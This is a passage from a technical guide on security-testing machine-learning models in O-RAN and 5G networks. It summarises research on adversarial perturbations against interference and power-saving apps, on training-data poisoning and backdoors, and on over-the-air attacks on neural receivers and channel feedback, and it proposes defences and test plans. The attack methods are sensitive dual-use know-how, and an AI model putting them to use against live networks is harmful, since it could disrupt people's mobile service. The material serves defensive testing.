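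Operators have little data for estimating these probabilities for attacks on network models. The steps may also depend on each other, since an attacker who can get into the database may also know how to avoid the checks. If so, multiplying separate estimates gives too low a figure. An average yearly loss can also understate a rare failure that would cut off emergency calls, a risk no operator should accept to save the price of a software check. Giving a range, here $400 to $8,000, is better than giving a single value because it at least shows how uncertain the estimate is.

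It makes sense for most operators to score the whole inventory with the O-RAN method first, using their own severity levels. They can then apply a model-specific method to anything that controls many cells or writes directly to the configuration, and run experiments when two assessors disagree about likelihood. Quantitative estimates are most useful for choosing between two expensive controls. Whatever the method, each score needs a date, a reason and a list of assumed controls, so that someone can revise it after an update, a new permission or an alarm.

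## Testing network-control models before deployment

An operator can feed the power-saving rApp false load reports in a laboratory to find out how far the reports must change before it switches off a busy cell. Mistakes made in the laboratory don't interrupt customers' calls.

### Setting up a test

The tester first decides what the attacker can see and change. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters, which gives the worst case. In a black-box test, the attacker works only from the model's inputs and outputs, which is closer to the position of a malicious xApp from another company. An application that can only read the shared data store can study a neighbouring application, but it needs write access to falsify that application's input.

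The tester then sets a bound, usually called ε (epsilon), on how far the input may change. Without a bound the test is trivial, since an attacker could make a full cell look empty by replacing every load report with zero. For a model f, true input x and change δ, an untargeted attack succeeds when f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and the size of δ is at most ε. A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x + δ) = t, where t is a particular wrong output such as "switch off both cells".

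An operator should translate ε into the units of its network. If loads run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 means that a cell at 60 percent load may appear to be anywhere from 55 to 65 percent loaded.

After making these choices, the tester measures the model's accuracy on true inputs and on inputs altered within several bounds. The last step is a closed-loop test, in which the model's commands change a real or emulated network and the changed network supplies the next inputs. During this test, the tester measures throughput, coverage and outages.

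### Why accuracy alone misleads

A jamming-detection model that labels every recording "clean" is 50 percent accurate on a test set of 500 jammed and 500 clean recordings. In a district where jamming occurs 1 percent of the time, the same model is 99 percent accurate, although it never detects jamming. Testers should therefore report missed jamming and false alarms separately.

Some errors also do more harm than others. If the power-saving rApp leaves an empty cell on, it wastes some electricity, but if it switches off a full cell at six in the evening, it slows hundreds of phones. An rApp that is right 99 times in 100 could still make its one mistake at the worst moment, and an attacker can time the mistake to do the most harm.

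Measuring accuracy on stored data can also overstate the effect of an attack. An attacker who needs four seconds to prepare each false input may greatly reduce a model's accuracy on stored data but have almost no effect on a controller that decides within one second.

### An attack on an interference classifier

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and network effects for one xApp and one rApp. Each attacker was a malicious application that could see the target's inputs and outputs and alter the inputs, but did not know the model's design, parameters or training data. In slides on the same work, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2026) add that the attacker could not send the model its own test queries.

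O-RAN controllers check certificates and signatures when an operator installs an application, which should keep out impostors. However, Gajjar and colleagues point out that these checks may miss dormant malicious code, and that most controllers do not monitor an application's behaviour after installation. An operator may also grant write access by mistake when read access would be enough.

The xApp's task was to detect jamming in a small LTE/5G network that the researchers built from open-source software and radio hardware. The network had one connected device, a jammer and a near-real-time controller, and its signals travelled over the air. The xApp received spectrograms, which are images of signal strength at each frequency over time, and a neural network labelled each one clean or jammed. When the xApp detected jamming, the base station adapted its transmission settings to the conditions.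 Otherwise, the base station used a fixed setting. The data set had 3,000 spectrograms, half of them jammed.

The malicious xApp first recorded the target's inputs and decisions and used them to train a copy of the model. It then used the copy to work out which changes would cause errors, and added those changes to spectrograms in the controller's database. The false data did not travel by radio, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an attacker with only a transmitter could do.

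Changes tailored to each spectrogram were too slow to compute. Each took 1.4 seconds with one copy, MobileNet, and 4 seconds with a larger one, DenseNet. A near-real-time controller acts within a second, so 64.5 percent of spectrograms would have passed unaltered with MobileNet and 87.5 percent with DenseNet. The attack therefore used a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that causes errors on many different inputs. The attacker computes it once, in advance, and can then add it to each new spectrogram almost instantly.

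The table shows the xApp's accuracy when the attacker used a universal perturbation. "Agreement" is how often the attacker's copy had the same output as the real model before any attack.

| Attacker's copy | Agreement | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the real model | 98.9% | 94.8% | 90.2% | 72.9% | 60.3% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
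| MobileNet | 82.8% | 99.3% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 89.8% | 72.0% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 99.3% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 89.5% | 76.4% |

The researchers count an attack as successful when accuracy falls below 50 percent, the level of random guessing. Attacks succeeded with only two of the copies, and only at the largest bound on changes to the data. At a bound of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 90 percent whichever copy the attacker used.

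A universal perturbation also changes the average spectrogram by less than its bound suggests. At ε = 0.5, the average change across the five copies was about 0.15, compared with 0.19 for tailored changes at ε = 0.2. Two attacks at the same bound may therefore differ in visibility, so a tester should record the actual change as well as the bound.

The network test used the MobileNet copy. Without an attack, the xApp detected the jammer and the base station adapted, which kept errors low. With the universal perturbation, the xApp missed the interference and the base station stayed on its fixed setting, so more blocks of data arrived with errors and throughput fell. Tailored changes worked less consistently because they often came too late. On stored data, DenseNet's tailored changes had looked stronger at ε = 0.5, leaving accuracy at 22.1 percent, compared with 37.3 percent for its universal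 perturbation.

A second version of the xApp used performance figures, such as signal quality and throughput, instead of images. A universal perturbation also caused errors in this version, so the weakness is not limited to image models.

### What the copies imply for access

At the largest bound, attacks built with the closest copy, DenseNet, did almost as much damage as attacks built with a copy that had the real model's design. Attacks built with the single-layer copy, which agreed with the real model on only 62.3 percent of inputs, did much less. This suggests that an operator can weaken the attack by hiding the model's outputs, since the attacker needs them to train a copy.

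But the ResNet row shows that high agreement with the real model does not guarantee a strong attack. ResNet agreed with the real model 98.8 percent of the time, yet its universal perturbation was the weakest of all at ε = 0.5, behind even the single-layer copy's. With tailored changes, ResNet did more damage than DenseNet at every bound up to 0.3. Two models can produce the same outputs on ordinary data and still have different weak points. A tester who tried only ResNet's universal perturbation would conclude that the xApp was fairly safe, so it is better to try several copies, including one with the real model's design.

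Access to a model's decisions should still be limited to the applications that use them. Hiding only the confidence scores would not have helped in this experiment, because the attacker needed only the final labels. Some decisions will leak anyway, because anyone who can see that a cell has been switched off knows what the power-saving rApp decided.

Write access matters more than a copy of the model, because an application that can only read the shared data cannot falsify them, even if its copy is perfect. An operator with limited time should therefore remove unnecessary write permissions first.

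### An attack on a power-saving rApp

Gajjar and colleagues tested an rApp that switches capacity cells on and off. These small cells add capacity inside the area of a larger coverage cell. The rApp's neural network reads recent load figures and chooses one of six actions, such as switching off one or both capacity cells. They trained and tested it on 40 days of load data from a city's network, recorded every 15 minutes.

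They used a targeted universal perturbation, which pushes the rApp towards one chosen action. These are the results with the MobileNet copy, which agreed with the real model 99.6 percent of the time:

| Bound (ε) | Any wrong action | The action the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.2 | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.3 | 49.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 68.8% |

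At ε = 0.3, the attacker changed half the decisions but got the desired action only a fifth of the time. A test that counted all errors together would overstate how well the attacker could control the cells. The attacker's success rate in getting the desired action fell between ε = 0.1 and 0.2, even though larger changes were allowed. The researchers saw a similar fall with another copy and suggest that clipping altered values to the allowed range caused it. Testing only at the largest bound could miss a weakness at a smaller one.

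An rApp has more time to act than an xApp, so an attacker could prepare a separate change for each cell. But one common method took almost 30 minutes to prepare 500 of these changes. That would be slow for an attack on thousands of cells, whereas a universal perturbation can be applied immediately.

The researchers measured the effect on service with RICtest, an emulator made by Keysight, a test equipment company with a co-author on the paper. The emulated network had three coverage cells and six capacity cells. When the attack switched off two capacity cells at peak time, their users moved to the coverage cell and throughput dropped sharply.

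In this setup, the rApp could not switch off the coverage cells, so the attack slowed connections but did not leave any area without a signal.

### Adversarial training and defensive distillation

Adversarial training means adding altered inputs to the training data, each with its correct answer. For the interference xApp, Gajjar and colleagues took 1,500 normal spectrograms and made seven altered versions of each, at bounds from 0.02 to 0.5. They then trained the model on all 12,000 spectrograms.

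Defensive distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities produced by another, the teacher. Raising a setting called the temperature, T, makes these probabilities softer, meaning closer together. If the teacher gives class i a raw score zᵢ, that class's probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all classes. With scores of 4 for "jammed" and 0 for "clean", T = 1 gives probabilities of 98 and 2 percent, while T = 20 gives 55 and 45 percent. Training on the softer probabilities makes it harder for an attacker to find a small input change that would alter the student's answer.

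Distillation and adversarial training both made the attack harder, but neither stopped it. To succeed, the attacker had to increase the average change by 0.05 against the distilled xApp and by 0.16 against the adversarially trained one. At an average change of 0.35, the attack beat the adversarially trained xApp too. The researchers think distillation did poorly because the attacker studies a copy of the model, where the weak points are still visible.

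For the rApp, adversarial training was again better overall at preventing the attacker's chosen action, though distillation did better at small bounds. The defenders had an advantage because they created their training examples with DenseNet, the same kind of copy that the attacker used. A real defender would not know which kind to expect, so protection against an unfamiliar one may be weaker.

*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), an earlier study, found the opposite ranking. It also tested attacks on an interference-classification xApp, but its attacker had detailed knowledge of the model. Distillation beat adversarial training and kept accuracy as high as 98.3 percent. The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the attacks differed. An operator therefore has to test each defence on its own model against the attackers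 it expects, rather than rely on a general ranking.

### Handover control

In *RAN-Aware Adversarial Training for Robust Near-RT RIC Handover Control*, Chakma and Choi (2026) studied an xApp that uses signal strength, signal quality, a phone's movement and the load on each cell to decide when to move the phone to another cell. They limited the attacker to physically plausible changes in the signal readings, with test levels from 0.5 to 3 decibels (dB). A bound in decibels is more useful than an abstract ε because a radio engineer can judge whether a 2 dB error would look suspicious.

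The attacker also waited until the current cell's signal was close enough to its neighbours' for a 2 dB error to change the decision. Averaging accuracy over a whole journey could hide such an attack, so testers should report results separately for these close decisions.

Chakma and Choi's defence was adversarial training, which they express as:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in C of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

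Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct decision, L for the size of the error, C for the set of plausible changes, and E for the average over the training data. The inner part finds the allowed change that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that error on average. Training began with changes of 0.5 dB, which were increased to 3 dB.

Under a 2.5 dB attack, the trained xApp maintained a throughput of 8.7 megabits per second, compared with a theoretical limit of about 16.3 at that average signal quality. The attack and the training both used the same limits, C, so the result applies only to attackers who stay within them. A faulty sensor or a cruder attacker may produce readings outside those limits, and the operator has to test those cases separately.

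### Poisoning during training

The attacks described so far alter the input of a trained model, which is called evasion. Some papers also call this "poisoning". For example, *KPI Poisoning* (2025) concerns performance figures in the near-real-time control loop, and *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) describes malicious xApps that "poison" spectrograms. An operator comparing test reports should check whether the attacker changed live data or training data.

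True poisoning can leave a backdoor, which makes the model take an action the attacker chose when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The model otherwise behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to find the backdoor because the test data do not contain the trigger. *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava et al., 2025) examines this attack on xApps based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Gajjar and colleagues note that an attacker can alter the vendor's code or training data before the operator receives the xApp.

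*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) proposes a subspace method to detect and clean such xApps. Subspace methods learn which combinations of measurements normally occur together, then remove the part of each input that does not fit. This can erase a trigger made of unusual values, but is less likely to help if the trigger looks like normal traffic, such as a certain load on a Friday evening.

If the vendor supplies the training procedure, an operator can run a simple experiment to measure how easily someone could poison the model in future. The operator adds false records to a copy of the training data, for example by marking one busy cell as empty every Friday evening, and retrains the model. It then tests whether the vendor's data checks catch the false records and, if they don't, how many are needed to change the model's decisions. This does not prove that the delivered version has not been poisoned.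 For that, the operator needs records of where the training data came from, or a model it has trained itself.

### O-RAN's required AI controls

In its 2026 security update, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists mandatory requirements for AI security. They include:

- integrity, confidentiality and access control for models
- secure data sources and prevention of data poisoning
- adversarial training
- model distillation
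- retraining and the use of several models together
- differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person
- explainable models
- "robust AI/ML models"

The update does not define "model distillation", so it is unclear whether it means the defensive kind that Gajjar and colleagues tested. Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, a paper with AT&T, describes the control as "distillation of teacher models". That could mean defensive distillation or the ordinary kind, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one so that it runs faster. Ordinary distillation is not meant to resist attacks. *xApp Distillation* uses the word for a third method, which combines the knowledge of several xApps in one model to avoid conflicts between them. An operator should therefore ask a vendor which method it used and how the model performed under attack.

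There is also some doubt about how binding the list is. The alliance calls the requirements mandatory, but Ericsson says it "recommends" such controls, and describes security for AI as still in an early phase. As with the threat report, ETSI's edition is older than the alliance's. *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1, which has no section on AI, while the alliance had reached version 14.0 by February 2026.

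A larger problem is that the list mostly names techniques and sets no results for a model to achieve. A vendor could train a model against tiny changes, bounded at 0.02, and truthfully say it had used adversarial training. The model might still fail at 0.1. The evidence from Gajjar and colleagues also suggests that a model trained with both adversarial training and distillation could remain vulnerable to a determined attacker. The operator therefore has to set its own bounds and pass marks.

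Outside certification does not yet fill this gap for xApps. In 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE planned security assurance specifications for the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management platform, but did not mention the near-real-time controller in its plan.

### A test plan with pass criteria

According to Ericsson, the vendor tests and scans network software before release, the operator scans it again, and any problem the operator finds should already be in the release notes. These scans look for software flaws and unsafe settings but do not measure how a model responds to false data, so the operator has to add tests for that.

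ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers several suitable techniques, including two that do not require the tester to know the correct answer for every input. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, if a cell's load rises and everything else stays the same, the power-saving rApp should not become more likely to switch that cell off. Differential testing gives two models the same input and checks whether their outputs differ, which is useful for comparing a new version with the old one.

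The table shows an example plan for the power-saving rApp. Its thresholds are invented, and each operator should set its own according to the harm it can accept.

| Test | What the operator does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Runs the rApp and its fallback on recent data that the vendor has not seen | The rApp saves more power than the fallback and leaves every busy cell on |
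| Predictable changes | Raises the load on one cell at a time | The rApp never becomes more willing to switch that cell off |
| Ordinary faults | Removes or delays load reports, or changes their units | The rApp leaves cells on or hands control to the fallback |
| Altered inputs | Attacks with several copies and with the real model, changing loads by up to 2, 5 and 10 percentage points | No busy cell goes off at 2 or 5 points, and fewer than 1 percent do at 10 |
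| Closed loop | Repeats the most harmful attacks in an emulator at peak time | Every street keeps coverage, and throughput falls by less than 10 percent |
| Poisoning | Retrains a copy with false records | The data checks find the records, or decisions about busy cells do not change |
| Recovery | Switches off the rApp during an attack | All cells are back on within five minutes |

The operator should choose the thresholds before seeing any results. Otherwise it will be under pressure to accept whatever the model achieves, especially if the launch date is close. The operator should also test the fallback against the same attacks.

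A pass is stronger evidence when it comes from more test runs. If the operator emulates 300 randomly chosen evenings and sees no outage, it can be about 95 percent confident that outages would occur on fewer than 1 percent of such evenings, because at a 1 percent rate the chance of seeing none in 300 is only about 5 percent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This calculation works for random faults but not for attacks, because an attacker will look for an evening on which the rApp fails.

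An operator does not always have to reject a model that fails a test. It can remove the rApp's permission to switch off coverage cells, restrict access to the load records or ask the vendor to retrain the model, and then repeat the test. The operator should also include the results in the risk assessment.

### From the laboratory to a live network

The experiments show what an attacker can do after gaining access, but not how often attackers gain it. Gajjar and colleagues gave their malicious application write access to the data. Obtaining that access may be the hardest step on a well-run commercial controller, but it may take no effort on a badly configured one.

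The tests were also smaller and simpler than a live network. The interference test had one connected device and a simplified link between the controller and the base station, and the power-saving test had nine emulated cells. A live network may have thousands of cells, equipment from several vendors and other applications that respond to the same events. If the power-saving rApp switches off a cell by mistake, a traffic-steering xApp might limit the damage by spreading the users over several neighbouring cells, or make it worse by sending them all to the same one.

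Sensitive operator data are scarce, and testers often have to simulate them, according to *2026.02 IORS* (2026), a meeting summary from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences. The summary calls for testing systems in realistic emulated environments before they go live. It also recommends using high-quality real data to build digital twins, which are detailed software replicas of a network. Operators have an advantage over academic researchers because they can replay their own traffic, including traffic from match days, storms and past outages.

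*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* describes an attack that exploits the near-real-time controller itself, rather than a model, to send users' traffic to a dead end. An xApp whose model passes every test may offer no protection against this attack, so the controller needs its own security tests.

The operator can reduce the remaining uncertainty by introducing the model in stages. At first, the rApp receives live data and records what it would do, while the existing method stays in control. If its proposed decisions are sound, it can take over a few capacity cells in an area with good overlapping coverage, and later a whole region. Passing a test covers only the version and permissions that the operator tested, so a retrained model or an rApp with new write access must repeat the relevant tests.

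## Testing models that process radio signals

An attacker with a radio transmitter does not need the write access to a controller's data that a malicious xApp or rApp requires, because every phone and base station has to receive whatever arrives on its frequency. Jammers already exploit this. *Jamming attacks in 5G wireless networks* (Forssell, Björkegren and colleagues, 2026) describes jamming as a practical threat that operators must be ready to detect, locate and counter.

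A test of a signal-processing model should measure how much more harm an attacker can do by misleading the model than by transmitting noise. If there is no difference, the model adds little to the operator's existing risk.

### Models that read radio signals

Most of these models depend on pilots, known signals that a transmitter sends so the receiver can estimate the channel. The channel is the way the path between two antennas, including echoes, changes a signal's strength and phase.

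| Model | What it does | Effect of a wrong output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam selection | Predicts the best antenna beam from a few measurements | Weak signal or a dropped connection | Specified in Release 19 |
| Channel prediction | Predicts the channel a short time ahead | Poorly aimed transmissions | Specified in Release 19 |
| Positioning | Estimates a phone's location | Wrong location | Specified in Release 19 |
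| Compressed channel feedback | Shortens the phone's report on its channel | Poorly aimed transmissions | Release 20 |
| Neural receiver | Estimates the channel and recovers the data | Lost data | Vendor's choice in 5G, possible larger role in 6G |
| Signal classification | Identifies the type of signal present | Missed jamming or a wrong response | Outside the three Release 19 features |

The Release 19 entries come from 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, which describes the 5G radio interface. A beam model may predict the strength of some beams from measurements of others, or future strength from past measurements. For channel prediction, 3GPP supports only models in the phone, so an operator may have to test them from outside. 3GPP finished the main specifications in 2025, but work on conformance tests for phones continues through 2026, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable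 AI Native RAN* (2025).

Compressed feedback is harder to standardise because it needs two matching neural networks, one in the phone and one in the base station, and different companies may supply them. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) lists joint training between vendors among the problems for Release 20.

A vendor can already install a neural receiver because it does not change the transmitted signal. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026) proposes that a 6G base station could send fewer pilots to phones that report support for this. This would free capacity for data, but a conventional receiver might not work with so few pilots, so switching back to one would also require restoring the pilots. The first binding 6G specifications are planned for Release 21.

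Signal classifiers have a wider range of uses. Zhang (2024) mentions telling Wi-Fi from cellular signals in shared bands and identifying rogue transmitters.

### Why an over-the-air attack is harder

The signal at one receiving antenna, on one frequency, is:

y = hx + gd + n

Here x is the legitimate signal and h is the channel it passes through. The attacker transmits d, which reaches the receiver through the attacker's own channel, g. Background noise is n.

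In a test on stored data, the tester adds a chosen change δ directly to the model's input. To produce the same change by radio, the attacker would have to send d = δ/g, which requires knowing g. Like h, g is a complex number, so it changes the signal's strength and phase. If the attacker's phase estimate is off by half a cycle, the disturbance has the opposite sign and may even help the model. The value of g also changes when the attacker, the receiver or nearby objects move.

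The attacker has little feedback to correct such mistakes. *On Assessing Vulnerabilities of the 5G Networks to Adversarial Examples* (Zolotukhin, Miraghaie and colleagues, 2022) points out that a radio attacker usually cannot see the model's input or output, and can change the input only by adding a transmission.

Timing errors also distort the attack. A delay of Δt shifts the phase at frequency f by 2πfΔt, so it affects each frequency differently. If a signal uses subcarriers (narrow frequency channels) 15 kHz apart, a timing error of one microsecond adds 5.4 degrees of phase shift from each subcarrier to the next. After about 67 subcarriers, the phase error reaches a full turn, and the attack pattern no longer has its intended shape.

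The third limit is power. Researchers usually state the ratio of attack power to signal power in decibels. 0 dB means equal power, −4 dB about 40 percent and −10 dB a tenth. A tester should check whether the ratio applies at the transmitters or at the receiver. Suppose a base station transmits at 40 watts and an attacker's handheld radio at 0.2 watts, with similar antennas. To reach −4 dB at a phone, the attacker's signal must lose 19 dB less along its path than the base station's. In open space, the attacker would have to be about nine times closer to the phone than the base station is, or within 50 metres if the base station is 450 metres away.

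Attacking the uplink is easier than attacking the downlink because the competing signal comes from a phone with power similar to the attacker's. A disturbance at the base station can also affect many users at once. Operators should therefore score models that process uplink and downlink signals separately.

Physical limits can greatly reduce how often an attack succeeds. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested fixed disturbances against models that recognise human activity from Wi-Fi signals. When the disturbances had to stay within realistic physical limits, the success rate fell from 59 to 30 percent on one data set and from 72 to 21 percent on another.

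Many studies leave out the attacker's channel. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 earlier studies, only four of which include it. Leaving it out tends to exaggerate the danger, but testers can also underestimate the danger, because a model may withstand an attack that ignores the channel and still fail against one designed for it. *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that ordinary attacks often fail over random channels, which makes robustness tests inaccurate.

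### An experiment with real radios

In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked a channel-prediction model using real transmitters. The model, FIRE, predicts the downlink channel from uplink pilots, so the client does not have to report it. They ran the experiment in a 10 by 7 metre laboratory, with a four-antenna Wi-Fi router as the base station, a client at 16 positions and a single-antenna attacker. Neither the router nor the client cooperated with the attacker.

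The attacker estimated g by listening to the router. This works because a radio path has the same effect in both directions at the same frequency. The researchers then computed a universal perturbation that accounted for different clients, phases and delays.

The disturbance had less than 5 percent of the client's average power at the router, or about −13 dB. It reduced the quality of the predicted channel, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, by about 4.1 dB from 17.8 dB. Random noise reduced it by about 2 dB. The estimated loss of spectral efficiency was 27 percent with the attack and 13 percent with noise. However, the researchers matched the peak amplitude of the two disturbances, not their average power, so the attack's advantage at equal power could be larger or smaller.

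The attack depended heavily on knowing g. Without that knowledge, its effect fell by 59.5 percent, to roughly 1.6 dB, which is no better than random noise. Knowing the model mattered less. In a simulation based on recorded signals, an attacker who used a substitute model caused a 5.7 dB drop, only 0.5 dB less than one who had the real model. An operator therefore gains little by keeping such a model secret if an attacker can collect similar training data.

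An attacker on a cellular network may find g harder to measure. Many mobile networks use separate uplink and downlink frequencies, so listening to the base station does not directly reveal the attacker's uplink channel. The attacker would have to predict it, which is much the same task as FIRE's.

Computing a disturbance also took at least 13 seconds, and a moving attacker's channel would change in that time. Faster methods may remove this obstacle, since the neural network in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) computed each disturbance in 0.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, though for a different kind of target.

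Liu and colleagues also attacked a positioning model, but only in simulation. This raised the median error from 1.04 to 1.75 metres, while random noise added at most 0.08 metres. The attack needed about half the power of the legitimate signal because one antenna had to disturb 16 receiving antennas at four routers.

### Attacks on compressed channel feedback

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated an attacker who transmits while a phone measures pilot signals from a base station. The phone estimates its channel by a conventional method, compresses the estimate with a neural network and reports it in 208 bits. A second neural network in the base station reconstructs the channel, and the base station uses the result to aim its signal. The phone's report can describe the wrong channel even when it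 arrives without bit errors, so ordinary error checks on the report do not reveal the attack.

The base station and the attacker each had 32 antennas. The attack used 40 percent of the pilots' transmitted energy (−4 dB), and the direct path to the phone was ten times as strong as the echoes. These are the resulting data rates, with every kind of interference at the same energy:

| Interference during the pilots | Rate (bits per second per hertz) | Loss |
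|---|---|---|
| None | 3.290 | – |
| Random noise in all directions | 3.277 | 0.4% |
| Random noise aimed at the phone | 2.988 | 9% |
| Attack on the conventional channel estimate | 2.662 | 19% |
| Attack on the whole chain, including the neural networks | 2.429 | 26% |

Aimed noise is a fairer comparison for the full attack than undirected noise, because the attacker also aimed its signal. It reduces the difference between the attack and noise from about 26 to 17 percentage points. The attack on the conventional estimate used no information about the neural networks, yet did almost three-quarters as much damage as the full attack. Much of the danger therefore comes from corrupting the pilots, so replacing the AI with conventional feedback might not remove it. A direct test would apply the same attack to the existing codebook method, in which the phone reports its channel using a standard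 set of patterns.

The simulated attacker also had major advantages. It knew both neural networks and the pilot schedule, its transmissions were synchronised with the pilots, and its average path to the phone was as good as the base station's. It knew the distribution of g but not its exact value. That was enough for the attack to work when there was a direct path, but when only echoes reached the phone, the rate fell by just 2 percent. Knowing the exact value of g raised that loss to 29 percent.

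### Attacks on neural receivers

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker show how a standard test can make a receiver look safer than it is. They simulated 5G uplink signals and two neural receivers, each followed by a conventional decoder that corrects errors in ten rounds.

Standard attacks did little better than random noise of equal power. These attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the error most. Over the decoder's ten rounds, the gradient shrank by a factor of more than 10,000, leaving these attacks almost no gradient to follow. The researchers then targeted the neural receiver's output before it reached the decoder. On the larger receiver, this attack destroyed half the data blocks at −10 dB, while random noise had to reach −1.5 dB to do the same.

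The difference of 8.5 dB means that a jammer would need about seven times as much power as the attack. This figure is useful to an operator because it expresses the added risk in terms of equipment and distance. The operator can treat the attack as jamming if the difference is close to zero, but the model needs its own entry in the risk assessment if the difference is large.

The figure of 8.5 dB is probably too high for a real attack. Saini and colleagues added the disturbance directly at the receiving antennas, without modelling the attacker's channel, and state that they did not demonstrate an over-the-air attack. The disturbance was also strongest on the parts of the signal that carry pilots. Random noise concentrated on those parts might have disrupted the receiver more than evenly spread noise, so a laboratory should include such noise in the comparison.

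### Defences inside the receiver

Adversarial training has the most supporting evidence. When Liu and colleagues applied it to FIRE, the retrained model recovered about half the prediction quality lost under a stronger attack than the one in their live test, but training took about 125 minutes instead of 5. Sanon, Sant and Schotten estimate a much larger increase in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, writing that robust models can require 100 to 1,000 times the resources to train.

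Zhai and colleagues retrained the feedback networks against an attack that kept adapting to them. With a strong direct path and an attack at −4 dB, this cut the error in the reconstructed channel by about half, but the data rate rose only from 2.429 to 2.586, recovering less than a fifth of the loss caused by the attack. A laboratory should therefore require vendors to report data rate as well as reconstruction error.

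Retraining can also make a model worse in normal use. In a separate comparison with equal training time, the defended networks had an error of 9.4 percent of the channel's energy when not under attack, compared with 5.9 percent for ordinary networks. Training with random noise hardly helped against the attack, so a vendor's claim that it trained a model on "noisy signals" is weak evidence of protection.

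A second approach is to clean or check the input. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses an additional neural network to protect a beam-selection model and reports 85 percent accuracy across different attack strengths, about 15 to 20 percent better than defensive distillation. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) compares each input with similar training examples and flags predictions that those examples do not support. When a prediction is flagged, the base station could measure all the beams, which would take some time and capacity. Both methods also add computation to every decision.

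Randomised processing makes small random changes to the signal before it reaches the model, so that the attacker cannot predict the exact input. Zolotukhin and colleagues list it as a known defence. The changes may reduce accuracy on genuine signals, and an attacker can design a disturbance that works on average across the possible changes. Liu and colleagues' attack already allowed for random phases and delays, so more random shifts of that kind would probably do little to stop it.

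The receiver can also run a conventional method alongside the model and compare the results. If the conventional receiver decodes a block correctly and the neural one does not, the model is the likely problem. Running both takes extra computing power, but a base station could limit this by checking only a sample of blocks. The comparison fails when both methods use the same corrupted pilots. In Zhai and colleagues' simulation, the phone's conventional estimate was already badly wrong before the neural network compressed it. A better check would use separate evidence, such as a second set of pilots or the signal strength that the phone measures after the base station has aimed its beam.

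Attackers can bias 5G location estimates by tampering with selected positioning signals while communication continues normally, according to *Network-Centric Anomaly Filtering and Spoofer localization for 5G-NR Localization in LAWNs* (2025). The attack also works on positioning systems that don't use AI, so agreement between a conventional estimate and a neural one does not prove that the location is right.

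### Reproducing realistic channels

A laboratory can start with a channel emulator, an instrument that adds echoes, delays and fading to real radio signals passing through cables. The emulator needs two independent paths, one for h and one for g. The cables keep the attack from disturbing anyone else's service.

3GPP publishes standard channel models for such tests, but testing with only one is not enough. Zhai et al. and Saini et al. both used the CDL-C model for the legitimate signal, with the same typical spread of echoes. An operator should add channels measured at its own sites, including a busy street, the inside of a building and a fast road. It should also test the attacker's path with and without a direct line of sight, because this made a large difference to compressed feedback.

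The tester should design each attack on one set of channels and measure it on another. An attack by Saini and colleagues destroyed nearly every block on the channels it was designed for, but at −12 dB it destroyed only about 0.014 percent of blocks on new channels. The test should also include timing and frequency errors, different numbers of attacker antennas, and movement during the attack. For each run, the laboratory should record the power at both the transmitter and the receiver.

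The laboratory should compare every attack with no interference and with evenly spread noise, aimed noise, and noise concentrated on the pilots, all at equal power. It should test both the model and the conventional method under each condition. It should also repeat the test with several trained copies of the model, because results can vary widely. Across three training runs at equal attack and pilot energy, Zhai and colleagues measured an average error of 2.9 times the channel's energy, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

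The equipment for the next stage exists. NVIDIA worked with the instrument maker Rohde & Schwarz to test a neural receiver with hardware in the loop. Ettus Research's *5G OAI Neural Receiver Testbed with USRP X410* describes a complete real-time 5G system that can compare a neural receiver with a traditional one. A laboratory could add an attacker's transmitter to such a system, first through cables and then over the air in a shielded room. If an attack succeeds in the emulator but fails in the shielded room, the operator can lower the attack's likelihood score, but only after checking that the attacker had a good estimate of g.

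## Monitoring inputs, accuracy and drift

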